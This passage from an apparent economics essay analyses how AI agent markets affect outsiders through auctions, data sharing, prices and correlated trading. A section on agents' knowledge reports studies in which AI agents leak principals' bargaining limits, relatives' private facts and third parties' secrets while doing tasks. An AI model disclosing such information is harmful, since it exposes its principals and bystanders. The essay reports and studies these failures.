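| Trustee reports $9 | A | $5 | $0 | $2 | $7 | $5 |
| Town rules out B | A | $5 | $0 | $0 | $5 | $5 |

A pays $5 in the last three rows because its vans cost B $5 and the permit would otherwise go unused. Counting C reduces the town's revenue by at least $4, so a town that judged its auctions by revenue would leave C out.

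**An estimated harm.** The auctioneer subtracts an estimate h(k) from the reported total for each outcome k and chooses the outcome with the highest result:

maximise Σ vᵢ(k) − h(k)

The bidders still have every reason to be honest, because none of them can change h. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe fixed adjustments like this, such as a reserve price, as the designer's own preferences over outcomes. They also cite a theorem by Kevin Roberts (1979), which applies when bidders might have any values over three or more outcomes. It shows that a rule that makes honesty the best strategy whatever others do must maximise a weighted sum of reported values plus a fixed adjustment for each outcome. A designer who wants honesty to be the best strategy in this sense therefore has little choice about the form of the estimate.

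The estimate can be rough, such as one from the surveys or house-price studies that economists use to value lost sleep, because any figure above $2 keeps B from winning in this example. If B would gain $30, B still wins, but its price rises by the $9 estimate, from $11 to $20, which works like a corrective tax. The town can give the extra $9 to C without affecting the bids, as long as the amount doesn't depend on what C says.

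But the estimate cannot rely on B's word alone. Suppose half of all couriers like B have silent vans and the other half have vans that would cost C $18. The average harm is $9, so without an inspection A always wins and total welfare is $5. If an inspector could tell the two kinds apart, silent couriers would win and raise total welfare to $7, while A would still beat the noisy ones and total welfare would stay at $5. The average would then be $6, so an inspection is worth up to $1 per auction.

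A trustee who knows C well may have better information than a regulator, but somebody has to provide the $2. If the town refunds it, the trustee can exaggerate C's loss for free. If the true loss were $1, the trustee would claim $9 and hand the permit to A, which lowers the total from 6 to 5. A fixed yearly budget avoids this if C keeps whatever the trustee doesn't spend, because the trustee then has a reason to weigh C's sleep against C's money.

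With **a ban**, the town rules out certain outcomes before anyone bids, and VCG still rewards honest reports about the outcomes that remain. Nobody has to put an exact price on C's sleep, and C pays nothing. But a ban can block a better outcome when the bidders' values are unusual. If B would gain $30, letting B win would bring the total to 20, and the ban keeps it at 5. Bidders also have a strong reason to lobby over which outcomes are banned. A ban makes more sense for harms that the town would not accept at any price, which is an argument about rights.

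VCG can also run short of money when both buyers and sellers have private information. In the first night delivery, VCG would charge the buyer the courier's cost of $6 and pay the courier the buyer's value of $8, so someone else would have to supply $2. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces this to a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. Under this theorem, no procedure for trade between a buyer and a seller with overlapping private values can be efficient, honest, voluntary and free of outside subsidy all at once. Including an estimate of the harm to residents narrows the gap because it raises what the buyer pays and lowers what the courier receives. With an estimate of $1, both amounts are $7, so no subsidy is needed, but nothing is left for the residents. With the true figure of $5, the delivery does not happen and no money changes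 hands.

### Auctioning compute, data and priority among agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose using auctions with equal virtual budgets to allocate computing power, access to proprietary datasets, specialised tools and places at the front of a queue. Selling many of these could harm losing bidders or outsiders, as with A and B's permit. A company that loses an exclusive dataset to a competitor is worse off than if nobody had bought it, and a large computing job may affect people near the data centre. Tomašev and colleagues say that a fair system also has to distribute "bads" such as agents' carbon footprint, but agents in their auction bid only for resources.

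Adding an estimated harm would be fairly simple, though the regulator would need an exchange rate to convert a $9 loss into the auction's virtual currency. If everyone received the currency, whether or not they had an agent, a trustee could also bid with the shares of people without agents. That would cover C's $2 without a separate fund.

Asking agents to report every harm themselves would be much harder. Suppose ten agents compete for five different time slots on a computing cluster. An agent that cares only about its own slots has to value 32 bundles, but one that also cares who gets the other slots has to value 11⁵ = 161,051 outcomes, because each slot can go to any of the ten agents or stay empty. Aldridge suggests that AI agents can easily report a few weights on features, such as price or battery life, but not full rankings. Agents might report harm in the same way, with weights on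 noise or delay. However, Aldridge's matching method, which uses such weights, assumes that each agent cares only about what it receives, and it doesn't make honest reporting the best strategy.

Resale is a bigger threat to all three ways of counting C. Suppose the town has kept the permit from B, and A now holds it. B would pay up to $13 for it, the $8 it would gain plus the $5 that A's vans cost it. A would accept anything above $11. Their agents settle on $12 within seconds, and C loses $9 after all. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's model, where owners can keep reselling until a deadline, the same firm ends up with the good no matter who had it first, and that firm is not always the best one. A charge for harm should therefore apply to whoever uses the permit, and a ban on B should also cover buying the permit from A.

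Current standards for agent commerce do not settle any of this. Aldridge reviews three of them. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, x402 handles payments, and ERC-8004 records agents' identities and reputations. Aldridge lists the question of who gets a resource that many agents want as "not yet answered", but does not list how the answer would affect people outside the market. These standards could still help. A payment system could charge the winning bidder a surcharge for estimated harm, though somebody with authority over the market would have to set it. Identity records could make it harder to invent residents, but only if they show which agents belong to the same owner.

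## When one person's data reveals another's

A courier company could plan quieter routes if it knew when people on a street were asleep, and many residents would sell it phone data that shows this. But people who live together tend to keep similar hours, so a resident who sells her own data also reveals something about when the rest of her household sleeps. When one person's data reveals information about someone else, the effect on that other person is called a data externality.

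### Data externalities and breaches

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) defines a data externality as the change in one person's welfare when other people share their data and that person doesn't. Better security could prevent a hacker from copying Ben's file at the courier company, but a data externality can affect him even when every system is secure and the company has no file on him. The effect can be positive, as when drivers who share their locations improve everyone's traffic directions.

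Some data describes several people directly. Uploading a contact list shares the details of everyone on it. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, which collected Facebook data from people who had agreed to take a survey and from their friends, who had not. Similarly, location data that records Anna having dinner with Ben also shows where Ben was.

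Data about one person can also reveal information about people who resemble them. Relatives share genes, and *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) cites a finding that DNA tests from 2% of a population make it possible to identify nearly everyone else. Refusing to share data can also reveal information. Some car insurers offer a discount to drivers who install a tracking device. Careful drivers are more likely to accept, so an insurer can infer that those who refuse are riskier and charge them more.

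### Two flatmates

Suppose Anna and Ben share a flat, and the courier company wants to know when each goes to sleep. Their bedtimes each have a variance of 1, in suitable units, and their correlation is 0.9. Keeping their own bedtime completely private is worth $10 to each person, and each loses privacy in proportion to the share of that bedtime's variance that the company can explain.

If Anna sells exact data, the company's best guess about Ben explains 0.9² = 81% of his variance, so he loses $8.10 of privacy without selling anything. Refusing to sell would protect only the other 19%, so he will sell for $1.90. The same is true for Anna, so if each expects the other to sell, both accept $1.90, and the company pays $3.80 in total for data that costs them $20 of privacy.

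Suppose full information about each person is worth $6 to the company. Total welfare is then $12 − $20 = −$8. But a market operator who inferred people's costs from the prices they accept would report a gain of $12 − $3.80 = $8.20. Participant surplus normally leaves out only outsiders, but when measured this way it also leaves out most of the sellers' losses.

A third flatmate, Cleo, doesn't use the service, but her bedtime has the same correlation with Anna's and Ben's. Anna's sale costs Cleo $8.10, and Cleo gets nothing for it. Ben's sale adds only 43 cents to her loss, because by then the company already knows most of what his data could reveal about her.

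### When markets share too much

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Too Much Data* that the price people accept for their data reflects only the privacy they have left to protect. The price can therefore be low even when people value privacy, although economists have often taken low prices as evidence that they don't value it much. In the paper's model, one platform offers each user a price for noisy data. With the flatmates' numbers, the platform would pay $5 for one person's data alone but only $2.22 each for both, so the data of both would cost $4.44 in total, less than the data of one.

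In this model, sharing a user's data creates value when the platform values the information more than the user values keeping it private. The market is efficient if every user who values privacy more than the platform values their information has data unrelated to anyone else's. If such a user's data is correlated with that of someone who cares less about privacy, the market leads to too much sharing once the first user values privacy highly enough.

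For an example without noise, suppose full information about each flatmate is now worth $10 to the company and Anna's privacy is worth only $5 to her. The result depends on Ben.

| | Ben's privacy is worth $12 | Ben's privacy is worth $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sells | Both | Anna only |
| Value of the information to the company | $20 | $18.10 |
| Anna's loss of privacy | $5 | $5 |
| Ben's loss of privacy | $12 | $32.40 |
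| Payment to Ben | $2.28 | $0 |
| **Total welfare** | **$3** | **−$19.30** |

In the first case, sharing still raises total welfare, though Ben is much worse off. In the second, closing the market would raise total welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that closing the market is an improvement whenever the harm that low-value users' data does to high-value users exceeds the most that sharing could gain from the low-value users. Competition doesn't reliably help, because with two platforms, users may split up to avoid revealing one another's information and lose the benefits of being on the same network.

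Choi and colleagues study a platform that sells a service and also earns money from its users' data, some of which harms non-users. In their model, everyone understands the terms perfectly. Suppose the service is worth $10 to Anna. She loses $6 worth of privacy if she uses it and $4 worth if she doesn't, because other people use it. The platform can charge her 10 − 6 + 4 = $8. If staying away kept her data private, the platform could charge only $4, so it gains from harming non-users. It collects too much of the data that reveals information about other people and, if anything, too little of the data that doesn't. Collecting some data is still worthwhile, because less sensitive facts, such as a user's age group, can improve the service enough to outweigh the loss of privacy.

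In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, an intermediary buys data about what consumers want, and sells it to a company that uses it to set prices. Consumers see the pooled data too and may learn about their own tastes from it. For each consumer, measuring knowledge as the share of variance explained,

change in total welfare = ½ × (what the consumer newly learns) − ⅛ × (what the seller learns)

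Sharing therefore raises welfare if consumers learn more than a quarter as much as the seller does. That is plausible for a new product that nobody has tried, but not for coffee that people buy every week. The intermediary's profit instead depends on whether the other consumers' data already reveals at least a third of what everyone's data would reveal together, so the intermediary may trade harmful data and ignore useful data. As the number of consumers grows, the payment to each one falls towards zero, at least when the data is anonymous and people's errors about their own tastes are unrelated.

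### What agents know about other people

A platform has to infer Ben's habits from Anna's, but her agent can read his messages to her. It may also have her calendar and contacts, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents can carry information from one setting into another where it doesn't belong. This could easily happen in a test scenario from *PrivacyFlow* (2026), where a mother's agent helps arrange her son's move to a new school and deals with school staff and another parent, among others. The agent knows about a diagnosis that it should share only with his occupational therapist and a suspension that it shouldn't mention to anyone.

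Agents also disclose information to get a deal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models in simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and sales. Depending on the model, agents revealed the worst terms their principal would accept in 2% to 80% of episodes. When a simple rule-based agent added one sentence stating that limit, its share of the available gain fell from 70% to zero. According to *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), the timing and size of an agent's concessions can reveal the limit even if the agent never states it. If Ben's finances resemble Anna's, her agent's bargaining may also reveal something about his limit.

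Principals have a good reason to demand discretion about their own limits, because they lose money when agents reveal them, but they have less reason to demand it for other people's secrets. An agent might win its principal more time to pay the rent by telling the landlord that the principal's mother has cancer, and the mother would lose her privacy. This risk is inferred from the incentives, since Liu measured only the disclosure of principals' own secrets.

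Experiments involving third parties are still small. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested what Gemini put into emails from its memory of a user. Gemini leaked 59 of the remembered facts (71%) at least once, although the conversations that led to the emails had not supplied them. The overall leakage rate was 31.9%. The leaked facts included relatives' names, the mother's maiden name and a family estrangement, but the rates don't separate facts about relatives from facts about the user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that managed its owner's mailbox and disclosed sensitive details from an email while trying to provide context. The mailbox also held another person's secret. This case shows that such leaks can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

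Hussain and colleagues tested whether eight open models can recognise other people's stake in shared data. They asked the models questions about 97 short scenarios, written by a language model, that involved data such as group photos, meeting notes and shared calendars. Six of the eight models correctly said more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people. Seven scored below 74% on questions such as who else the data concerned, and five scored below 77% on whether sharing it was appropriate. The ownership result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the right answer was always yes and a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The models also came from older families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Models that answer privacy questions correctly may still fail to protect privacy while carrying out a task.

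### Why Anna's consent doesn't cover Ben

People who consent give up only their own claims. Anna can accept a loss of her own privacy for $1.90, but she has no authority to accept Ben's loss of $8.10 for him, and he can't prevent that loss by refusing. Clearer privacy notices wouldn't help, because both flatmates already understood exactly what the sale would reveal.

The law could also require Ben's consent. That is practical for a message he wrote, since Anna's agent can ask him before passing it on. *Who are you?* (2026), which describes AI imitations of people built from their chat archives, applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity, under which sending a message in a private conversation isn't consent to its use elsewhere. But requiring consent for correlated data would give every relative a veto over Anna's DNA test and every flatmate a veto over her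 sleep data, so one person could block medical research that a thousand relatives wanted to join.

Choi and colleagues show that asking every user to opt in can completely fail to protect privacy. Suppose a platform wants extra data, and sharing it means each user loses privacy worth $5. If everyone else agrees, a user loses $3 of that anyway, so a $2 discount is enough to persuade them. The platform raises its price by $2 and offers the discount, so everybody agrees, pays the same as before and loses $5 worth of privacy.

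A ban on such discounts helps if the extra data does little for the user. The European Union's data protection law comes close to such a ban, because companies generally may not offer a worse service to people who refuse consent. But suppose agreeing improves the service by $1, and a user who refuses still loses $4.60 of the $5 when everyone else agrees. Agreeing then adds only 40 cents to the loss, so each user gains 60 cents by agreeing, and all of them can end up $4 worse off than if everyone had refused. For data that reveals a lot about others and isn't essential to the service, Choi and colleagues conclude that an outright ban may be necessary.

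### Taxes, filters and data unions

A corrective tax on each sale of data would work if the authority knew whose data revealed whom. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this takes a huge amount of information, so they also consider a flat tax. In the earlier case where Ben's privacy is worth $40, a flat tax has to exceed $13.10 to stop Anna's sale. That tax would also stop a sale by Dan, who lives alone and whose data reveals nobody else. Dan's privacy is worth $5 to him, so his sale creates $5 of value. The flat tax is therefore an improvement only if there are no more than three people like Dan for every household like Anna and Ben's.

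Acemoglu and colleagues prefer to remove the correlation before the company sees the data. A trusted mediator collects everyone's data and subtracts whatever it reveals about people who don't want to share. Here the mediator would subtract 0.9 times Ben's bedtime from Anna's (both measured from the average) and pass on the remainder, which reveals nothing about Ben. The remainder explains 19% of the variance in Anna's bedtime. It is worth $1.90 to the company and costs Anna 95 cents, so total welfare is 95 cents instead of −$19.30.

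Acemoglu and colleagues overlook a drawback of the filter. They state that it leaves the information about sellers unchanged, but this can't be true when someone with correlated data refuses to sell. A company that knew Anna's exact bedtime could always explain 81% of the variance in Ben's. The mediator also needs Ben's data to protect him, and he may dislike that as much as the original sale.

Removing names does not fully protect people from what others' data reveals. Bergemann and colleagues show that in their basic model the intermediary chooses to anonymise data because this makes it cheaper to buy, but a person who refuses to share suffers the same externality either way. Removing names from messages can protect the people mentioned, though *Who are you?* notes that it can also limit what a system is able to recall. Someone may still be identifiable without a name, as when Anna has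 only one brother and her message says "my brother".

If people could bargain together, they could charge for the whole loss. In the first example, each flatmate's privacy is worth $10, and full information about each is worth $6 to the company. A union of Anna and Ben would refuse anything under $20, and the company would offer at most $12, so there would be no sale, which is the right result. If the information were worth $30 in total, they would sell for between $20 and $30, compared with $3.80 when they sell separately.

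But the company can try to break the union. It could pay Anna just over $10 to leave, after which Ben would sell for $1.90. The total, slightly more than $11.90, is still less than the $12 the information is worth. Bergemann and colleagues find that the cost per person of this "divide and conquer" strategy shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A union therefore needs a rule that stops members from selling on their own. It also needs to include people like Cleo, whose privacy Anna and Ben could otherwise sell. And a majority vote doesn't account for how much each person would lose, so ten people like Anna could outvote one like Ben.

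### Limits on use

Another approach is to restrict what people may do with information, whoever supplied it. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people, including the results of relatives' tests. If Anna's sister takes a test, Anna's employer may not use the result against Anna, and nobody has to work out which relative should have consented. But the act doesn't cover life insurance, and a rule like this does little when the harm is that other people know. A ban on using information to set insurance premiums can't protect someone whose family learns that he is gay before he is ready to tell them.

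A limit on what an agent reveals can apply when it sends a message outside the system. Anna's agent could move a meeting because of Ben's hospital appointment and tell the other side only that she is busy. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that people distinguish between versions of a disclosure. They showed 169 participants messages that varied in how much detail they gave and how easily they identified someone. One participant, asked to imagine a friend's agent describing the participant's recent trauma to a mutual friend, accepted general versions and rejected detailed ones. Overall, participants were less willing to accept identifying details when an AI agent shared the information than when a person did.

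Telling an agent to be discreet may not stop it from leaking private information. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of negotiating agents, GPT-4 leaked 61.4% of private items when it had to infer what was sensitive and 56.0% when it was given explicit privacy instructions. GPT-4 is an old model, but Liu also found that neither prompting nor a guard written in code substantially improved the overall conduct of the one newer model used for that test.

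The rule that did best in Zhang and Zhu's simulated hospital-data market made whoever receives the data liable for harm. Such a rule could deter some of the misuse that instructions and filters fail to prevent. In the case of the boy changing schools, it would give anyone who received his diagnosis by mistake a reason not to act on it.

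## Harm that reaches outsiders through prices

Agents can make a stranger worse off through prices alone, without disturbing him or learning anything about him. When they find flats for more newcomers than a town used to attract, rents rise, and a tenant who has never used an agent pays $10 more a month. This is a pecuniary externality, whereas the noise of a van is a direct (or "technological") one.

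The tenant's landlord receives the $10, so total welfare doesn't change, but participant surplus can. If the landlord lets the flat through an AI agent and the tenant doesn't have one, the market's operator counts the landlord's $10 but not the tenant's loss. It then reports a gain of $10, although the town has no more housing than before.

### Why the losses usually cancel

Some tenants will move out. A tenant who values his flat at $1,004 a month leaves when the rent rises from $1,000 to $1,010. He loses $4, the landlord gains $10, and the flat goes to a newcomer who values it at $1,010 or more, so total welfare rises by at least $6. Economists usually leave price effects out of efficiency because changing prices move things to the people who will pay most for them. A rule against every loss of this kind would also forbid anyone from opening a shop that undercuts its competitors.

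Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, work out when this reasoning holds. They imagine adding a very small tax on one good to a competitive market. The government also pays or charges each household whatever keeps it exactly as well off as before. If the government has money left over, it could share it out and make everyone better off, so the original market was inefficient.

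1. The tax changes prices. A household that buys ten units of something whose price rises by $1 needs $10 in compensation. It may buy slightly less, but this hardly changes the sum, because the last unit was worth only just what it cost.
2. Whoever sells those ten units gains $10, which the government can collect. Buyers buy exactly what sellers sell, so these payments add up to zero.
3. Only one kind of effect remains. Households and firms also care about things that they take as given, such as noise. Call these things z.

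money left over = rise in profits due to changes in z − extra compensation households need due to changes in z

If no z changes, no small tax can help everyone. This result relies on the assumptions of the first welfare theorem and on prices that reflect true costs. The theorem assumes a market for everything people care about, which is especially demanding because people must be able to insure against every event that matters and borrow against their future income.

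No real economy meets all these conditions, and when one fails, ordinary trading can change the z's. For example, a fire insurer that can't watch its customers sets the premium according to how careful they are on average. Each customer takes the premium as given and is a little careless, which raises the premium for everybody. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that the government should subsidise fire extinguishers and tax alcohol.

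### When people cannot insure

Future prices also belong among the z's when people cannot insure against them. Let nᵢ be what person i buys minus what i sells in some future circumstance, such as a recession. Let mᵢ be how much i values a dollar in that circumstance, measured in today's dollars and before allowing for how likely it is. If the price rises by Δp, the effect on welfare in that circumstance is

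change in welfare = −Δp × Σ mᵢnᵢ

The n's add up to zero because purchases equal sales. If m is the same for everyone, the whole sum is also zero. Full insurance would equalize m. For instance, if a dollar in a recession is worth $1.50 to the tenant and $1 to the landlord, the landlord could profitably sell the tenant insurance against recessions until the two values were equal. Without that insurance, a $10 rent rise in a recession costs the tenant $15 and brings the landlord $10, a net loss of $5.

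The tenant and the landlord could then both gain from different rents. Suppose a recession and a boom are equally likely, and that a dollar is worth $1.50 to the tenant in a recession and 50 cents in a boom, but $1 to the landlord in either. Lowering the rent by $10 in a recession and raising it by $12 in a boom is worth, on average, ½ × (15 − 6) = $4.50 to the tenant and ½ × (12 − 10) = $1 to the landlord.

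The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved a general result of this kind in 1986. In their model, people trade financial assets today and several goods next year, once they know what has happened. There are too few assets to insure against every risk. Each person has already chosen the best portfolio at the prices they expect, so a tiny change to it hardly affects them directly. But if a planner slightly changes many portfolios at once, next year's incomes change, which shifts demand for goods and therefore their relative prices. The new prices move money between buyers and sellers, which partly makes up for the missing insurance. Under certain technical conditions, and for almost any mix of tastes and resources, some such change makes everyone better off using only the assets that already exist.

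The theorem does not show how large the improvement is or in which direction people's choices should change. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, give two numerical examples. In farming terms, one group grows wheat, which does best in wet years, and the other grows beans, which do best in dry years. Neither can buy insurance, so both choose methods that protect them in their bad year. If everyone took more risk, wheat would be cheaper in wet years, when bean growers are poor, and beans would be cheaper in dry years, when wheat growers are poor. Each group's expected utility would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106, or about 0.1%. In the second example, with different yields, everyone gains from taking less risk. So a regulator who knows only that insurance is missing can't tell whether to encourage or discourage caution.

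### A price that tightens a borrowing limit

Rosa runs a courier business with one van. The van is worth $20,000, and her bank will lend her half of its value. She borrows all she can to add refrigerated storage, and each dollar she borrows earns her 30 cents a year more than the interest on it. Then agents for large fleets start selling spare vans, and the price of a used van falls by $1,000. On each van sold, the buyer gains the $1,000 that the seller loses. Rosa isn't buying or selling, but she can now borrow $500 less, which costs her $150 a year. Nobody else gains that $150, because the bank lends the $500 to someone who earns barely enough from it to cover the interest.

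No fleet's agent has a reason to consider Rosa. Suppose that selling one more van gains its owner $50 and lowers the price by $20. If the town has 300 couriers like Rosa, each can borrow $10 less and loses $3, or $900 altogether. The sale therefore lowers total welfare by about $850. If none of the couriers wanted to borrow up to the limit, the same sale would raise total welfare by $50. (Falling prices can also force people to sell, which pushes prices down again, and this is more dangerous when many agents use similar strategies.)

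Loosening credit does not always help. In *Incomplete financial markets with real assets and wealth-dependent credit limits*, Hoelle, Pireddu and Villanacci study an economy where people's credit limits depend on their wealth. They show that its markets are almost always inefficient, and give an example in which tighter limits make everyone better off.

Borrowing limits can also lead firms to automate too much. In the model in *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022), workers who lose their jobs to machines need time to find new ones and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime, and firms ignore this when they decide how much to automate.

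### Firms that automate away one another's customers

"The AI Layoff Trap" (2026) describes another way layoffs can harm people outside the firm. Workers who lose their pay buy less, so every firm in the industry loses sales, including firms that laid off nobody.

In one of the paper's examples, a task costs 1 if a person does it and 0.3 if AI does it, so automating it saves 0.7. Workers recover 30% of their lost pay elsewhere, so each automated task lowers their income by 0.7. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales. If there are five equal firms, the one that automates bears only a fifth of this loss, or 0.07. Automation also becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. With friction of 1, a firm that has already automated a share α of its tasks pays an extra α to automate the next.

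Each firm keeps automating until α = 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.63. If the firms wanted to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. A tax equal to the loss each firm imposes on its rivals, 0.35 − 0.07 = 0.28 per automated task, would make each firm stop at 0.35.

| | Five firms compete | Joint profit is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 63% | 35% |
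| Rise in profits, as a share of the original wage bill | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| Fall in workers' income, as a share of the original wage bill | 44.1% | 24.5% |

Workers and owners both do worse under competition. More competition widens the gap, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A single firm would stop at 35%, while a very large number of firms would go to almost 70%. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, connects this to Marx's argument that competition forces firms to do things that undermine the economy they all depend on.

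The paper adds up profits and wages but leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices, which is a serious weakness. In its basic model, AI produces exactly as much as the workers did. Suppose an industry sells 100 units for $100 and layoffs cut spending to $90. It still makes 100 units, so the price falls to 90 cents. The firms lose $10 of revenue, but anyone whose income hasn't changed can buy more. Much of the firms' loss is a transfer to those buyers, as with the tenant and the landlord. The paper acknowledges in a later extension that its measure understates gains to consumers. Its target, the amount of automation that maximises joint profit, is also what a cartel would choose. But this target gives no weight to workers' lost wages, and giving them some weight would justify a higher tax. The figure of 0.28 could therefore be too high or too low.

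The result also depends heavily on the 30% of pay that workers recover. If they soon found jobs that paid as well as the old ones, no sales would be lost and the right tax would be zero. If the new jobs paid 20% more, firms would automate too little, and the paper's formula would give a subsidy of 0.08. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a wide range of possible outcomes. In its modest scenario, AI raises US unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In its extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

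Owners' spending helps less than one might expect. If owners spent 30% of their profits on the industry's products, firms in the example would still automate 61% of tasks. A central bank could do more by cutting interest rates to keep total spending up, but the model leaves this out.

Existing taxes also encourage firms to replace workers. According to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective US tax rate is 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. Some of what a firm saves by replacing a worker is tax that the government no longer collects. Narrowing the gap between these rates would discourage the least useful automation without requiring the government to count automated tasks.

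### Could bargaining stop the layoffs?

"The AI Layoff Trap" also considers giving every worker an AI agent to bargain over layoffs. Its March 2026 version argues that this cannot close the gap, because most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, which take no part in the bargaining. If workers negotiated severance pay of 0.2 per task, the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to 20.

But that calculation counts severance pay as a cost to firms and not as a gain to workers. If severance pay is counted as both, the best level of automation is 45%, because workers spend some of the money on the industry's products. Firms that have to pay 0.2 per task in severance also choose 45%, so the gap disappears. A legal minimum for severance pay could therefore work as well as the tax, and the money would go to the people who lost their jobs. Free bargaining is unlikely to settle on exactly 0.2,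 because workers who could refuse to be replaced would want at least the 0.7 they would lose, and firms would then automate almost nothing.

An agreement among the firms would work only if all five joined and kept to it. If four of them acted together, they would automate 42% of their tasks, while the fifth would stay at 63% and benefit from the others' restraint. Each of the four would also do better by leaving the agreement. Even if they all stayed, competition authorities would probably object to rivals agreeing on how to run their businesses.

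The paper's claims have become narrower. According to its March abstract, only a corrective tax on automation could eliminate the problem. The version Ganz quoted in August omitted "only" and limited the model to "a transitioning economy". The weaker claim is easier to defend, given what mandatory severance pay could do.

### Memory chips and cheap phones

AI data centres need so much memory that they have raised the price of phones. The market research company IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. Android Authority reported IDC's forecast in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall about 14%, then fall further in 2027. It expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027,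 down from 533 million in 2025. Some phones that would have sold for under $200 will presumably sell for a little more, so the drop doesn't mean that 353 million people will go without one.

Suppose higher memory prices add $30 to the price of a phone that used to cost $150. A buyer who still buys the phone loses $30, which the chip maker gains. Another buyer, who would pay at most $160, goes without the phone and loses the $10 gain they would have made at the old price. The memory goes instead to a data centre that was willing to pay at least $30 more for it. Measured in dollars, this outcome is as efficient as the one in the example of the newcomer's flat. It is also very unequal, since chip makers' shareholders and AI companies' customers gain while people who can only afford a cheap phone are hit hardest.

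Part of the loss may also be inefficient. Suppose a courier who gets all his work through his phone can't borrow $180 to replace it when it breaks. He loses $400 in earnings while he saves up, and nobody else gains that money. Prices may also stay above costs for longer than they would with more competition, because a handful of companies make most of the world's memory. And someone who can no longer afford a phone may have no way to use an agent, so she would no longer be counted in participant surplus. The size of these losses is unclear, but most of the price rise is probably a transfer.

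### Agents that lower prices for everyone else

Price effects can also help outsiders. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which agents' mistakes about what people want push prices down, and the lower prices can help consumers more than the mistakes hurt them.

Suppose one company sells an item that costs nothing to make. Six people value it at $10 and four at $5. The company would earn $60 by charging $10 and $50 by charging $5, so it charges $10. Then two of the six start using agents that underestimate how much they value the item and refuse to pay more than $5. Charging $10 would now bring in $40, so the company cuts the price to $5 and all ten people buy. Each of the six gains $5, including the four of them who have no agent. Total welfare rises from $60 to $80 because the four people who value the item at $5 now get it too. If another agent wasted $5 on an item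 its principal had no use for, consumers would still be $25 better off overall.

The gain is more than a transfer because the company had market power and was charging too much. Agents that make the opposite mistake and pay too readily would raise prices for people without agents. Sellers' software can also raise those prices. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between their owners. They also cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations.

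### When to tax and when to redistribute

If gains to others cancel the losses and the objection is that the losers are poor, giving them money is better than taxing the activity. Suppose the memory in one phone is worth $60 to a data centre and $40 to a poor buyer. A tax that moved the memory to the buyer would waste $20. If the government instead took $45 of the chip maker's extra profit and gave it to the buyer, he would have more than the memory was worth to him, and the data centre could still use the memory. As with the income weights for Mill Street, this argument holds only if somebody actually makes the payment.

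Where the losses don't cancel, it often makes sense to start by supplying whatever is missing, such as credit or insurance. Rosa lacks credit, so a $500 loan guarantee would help her more directly than a tax on selling vans. In the automation example, raising unemployment insurance from 30% to 80% of lost pay would cut the lost sales per task from 0.35 to 0.10 and the necessary tax from 0.28 to 0.08. A basic income would protect people from poverty, but it wouldn't reduce the tax, because they would receive the same amount whether or not a firm automated their jobs.

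Beraja and Zorzi find that a government that cannot fully support displaced workers should tax automation to slow it down. The tax is a second-best policy because it also delays some worthwhile automation.

Making everyone better off is harder. Greenwald and Stiglitz point out that a government often can't tell which type of consumer it is dealing with, so it can't compensate each person separately. If it can only tax goods and give everybody the same payment, making everyone better off generally requires more taxable goods than types of consumer. In practice, a tax on automation or memory chips would therefore leave some people worse off, and the case for it depends on how much weight to give their losses.

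## Risk to everyone when many agents act alike

The fleet agents that sold spare vans in Rosa's town would do more damage if they all sold on the same day. They are more likely to do so if they run on the same AI model, read the same news or copy one another. Each fleet picks the model that works best for it, and no fleet is charged for its part in making the whole market move together.

### The cost of choosing the most popular model

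Suppose 10,000 agents trade used vans across a country. Each agent buys on some days and sells on others, and its net purchases have a standard deviation of one van. For N agents,

variance of total net purchases = N + N(N − 1)ρ

where ρ is now the correlation between any two agents. If they decide independently (ρ = 0), purchases and sales mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is √10,000 = 100 vans. If ρ is 0.1, it is √10,009,000, or about 3,160 vans. Someone comparing two of these agents would hardly notice the resemblance, since one agent's trades explain only 1% of the variance in the other's.

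Dealers can absorb small swings, but large ones move prices sharply and hurt people like Rosa, who borrows against her van. Suppose the harm to people outside the market averages a tenth of a cent per unit of variance. Suppose also that the best model earns its user $1 a day more than any other, that its users' trades have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, and that everyone else trades independently.

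| Users of the best model | Users' extra gain | Harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 | −$10 |
| 5,000 | $5,000 | $2,510 | $2,490 |
| All 10,000 | $10,000 | $10,009 | −$9 |

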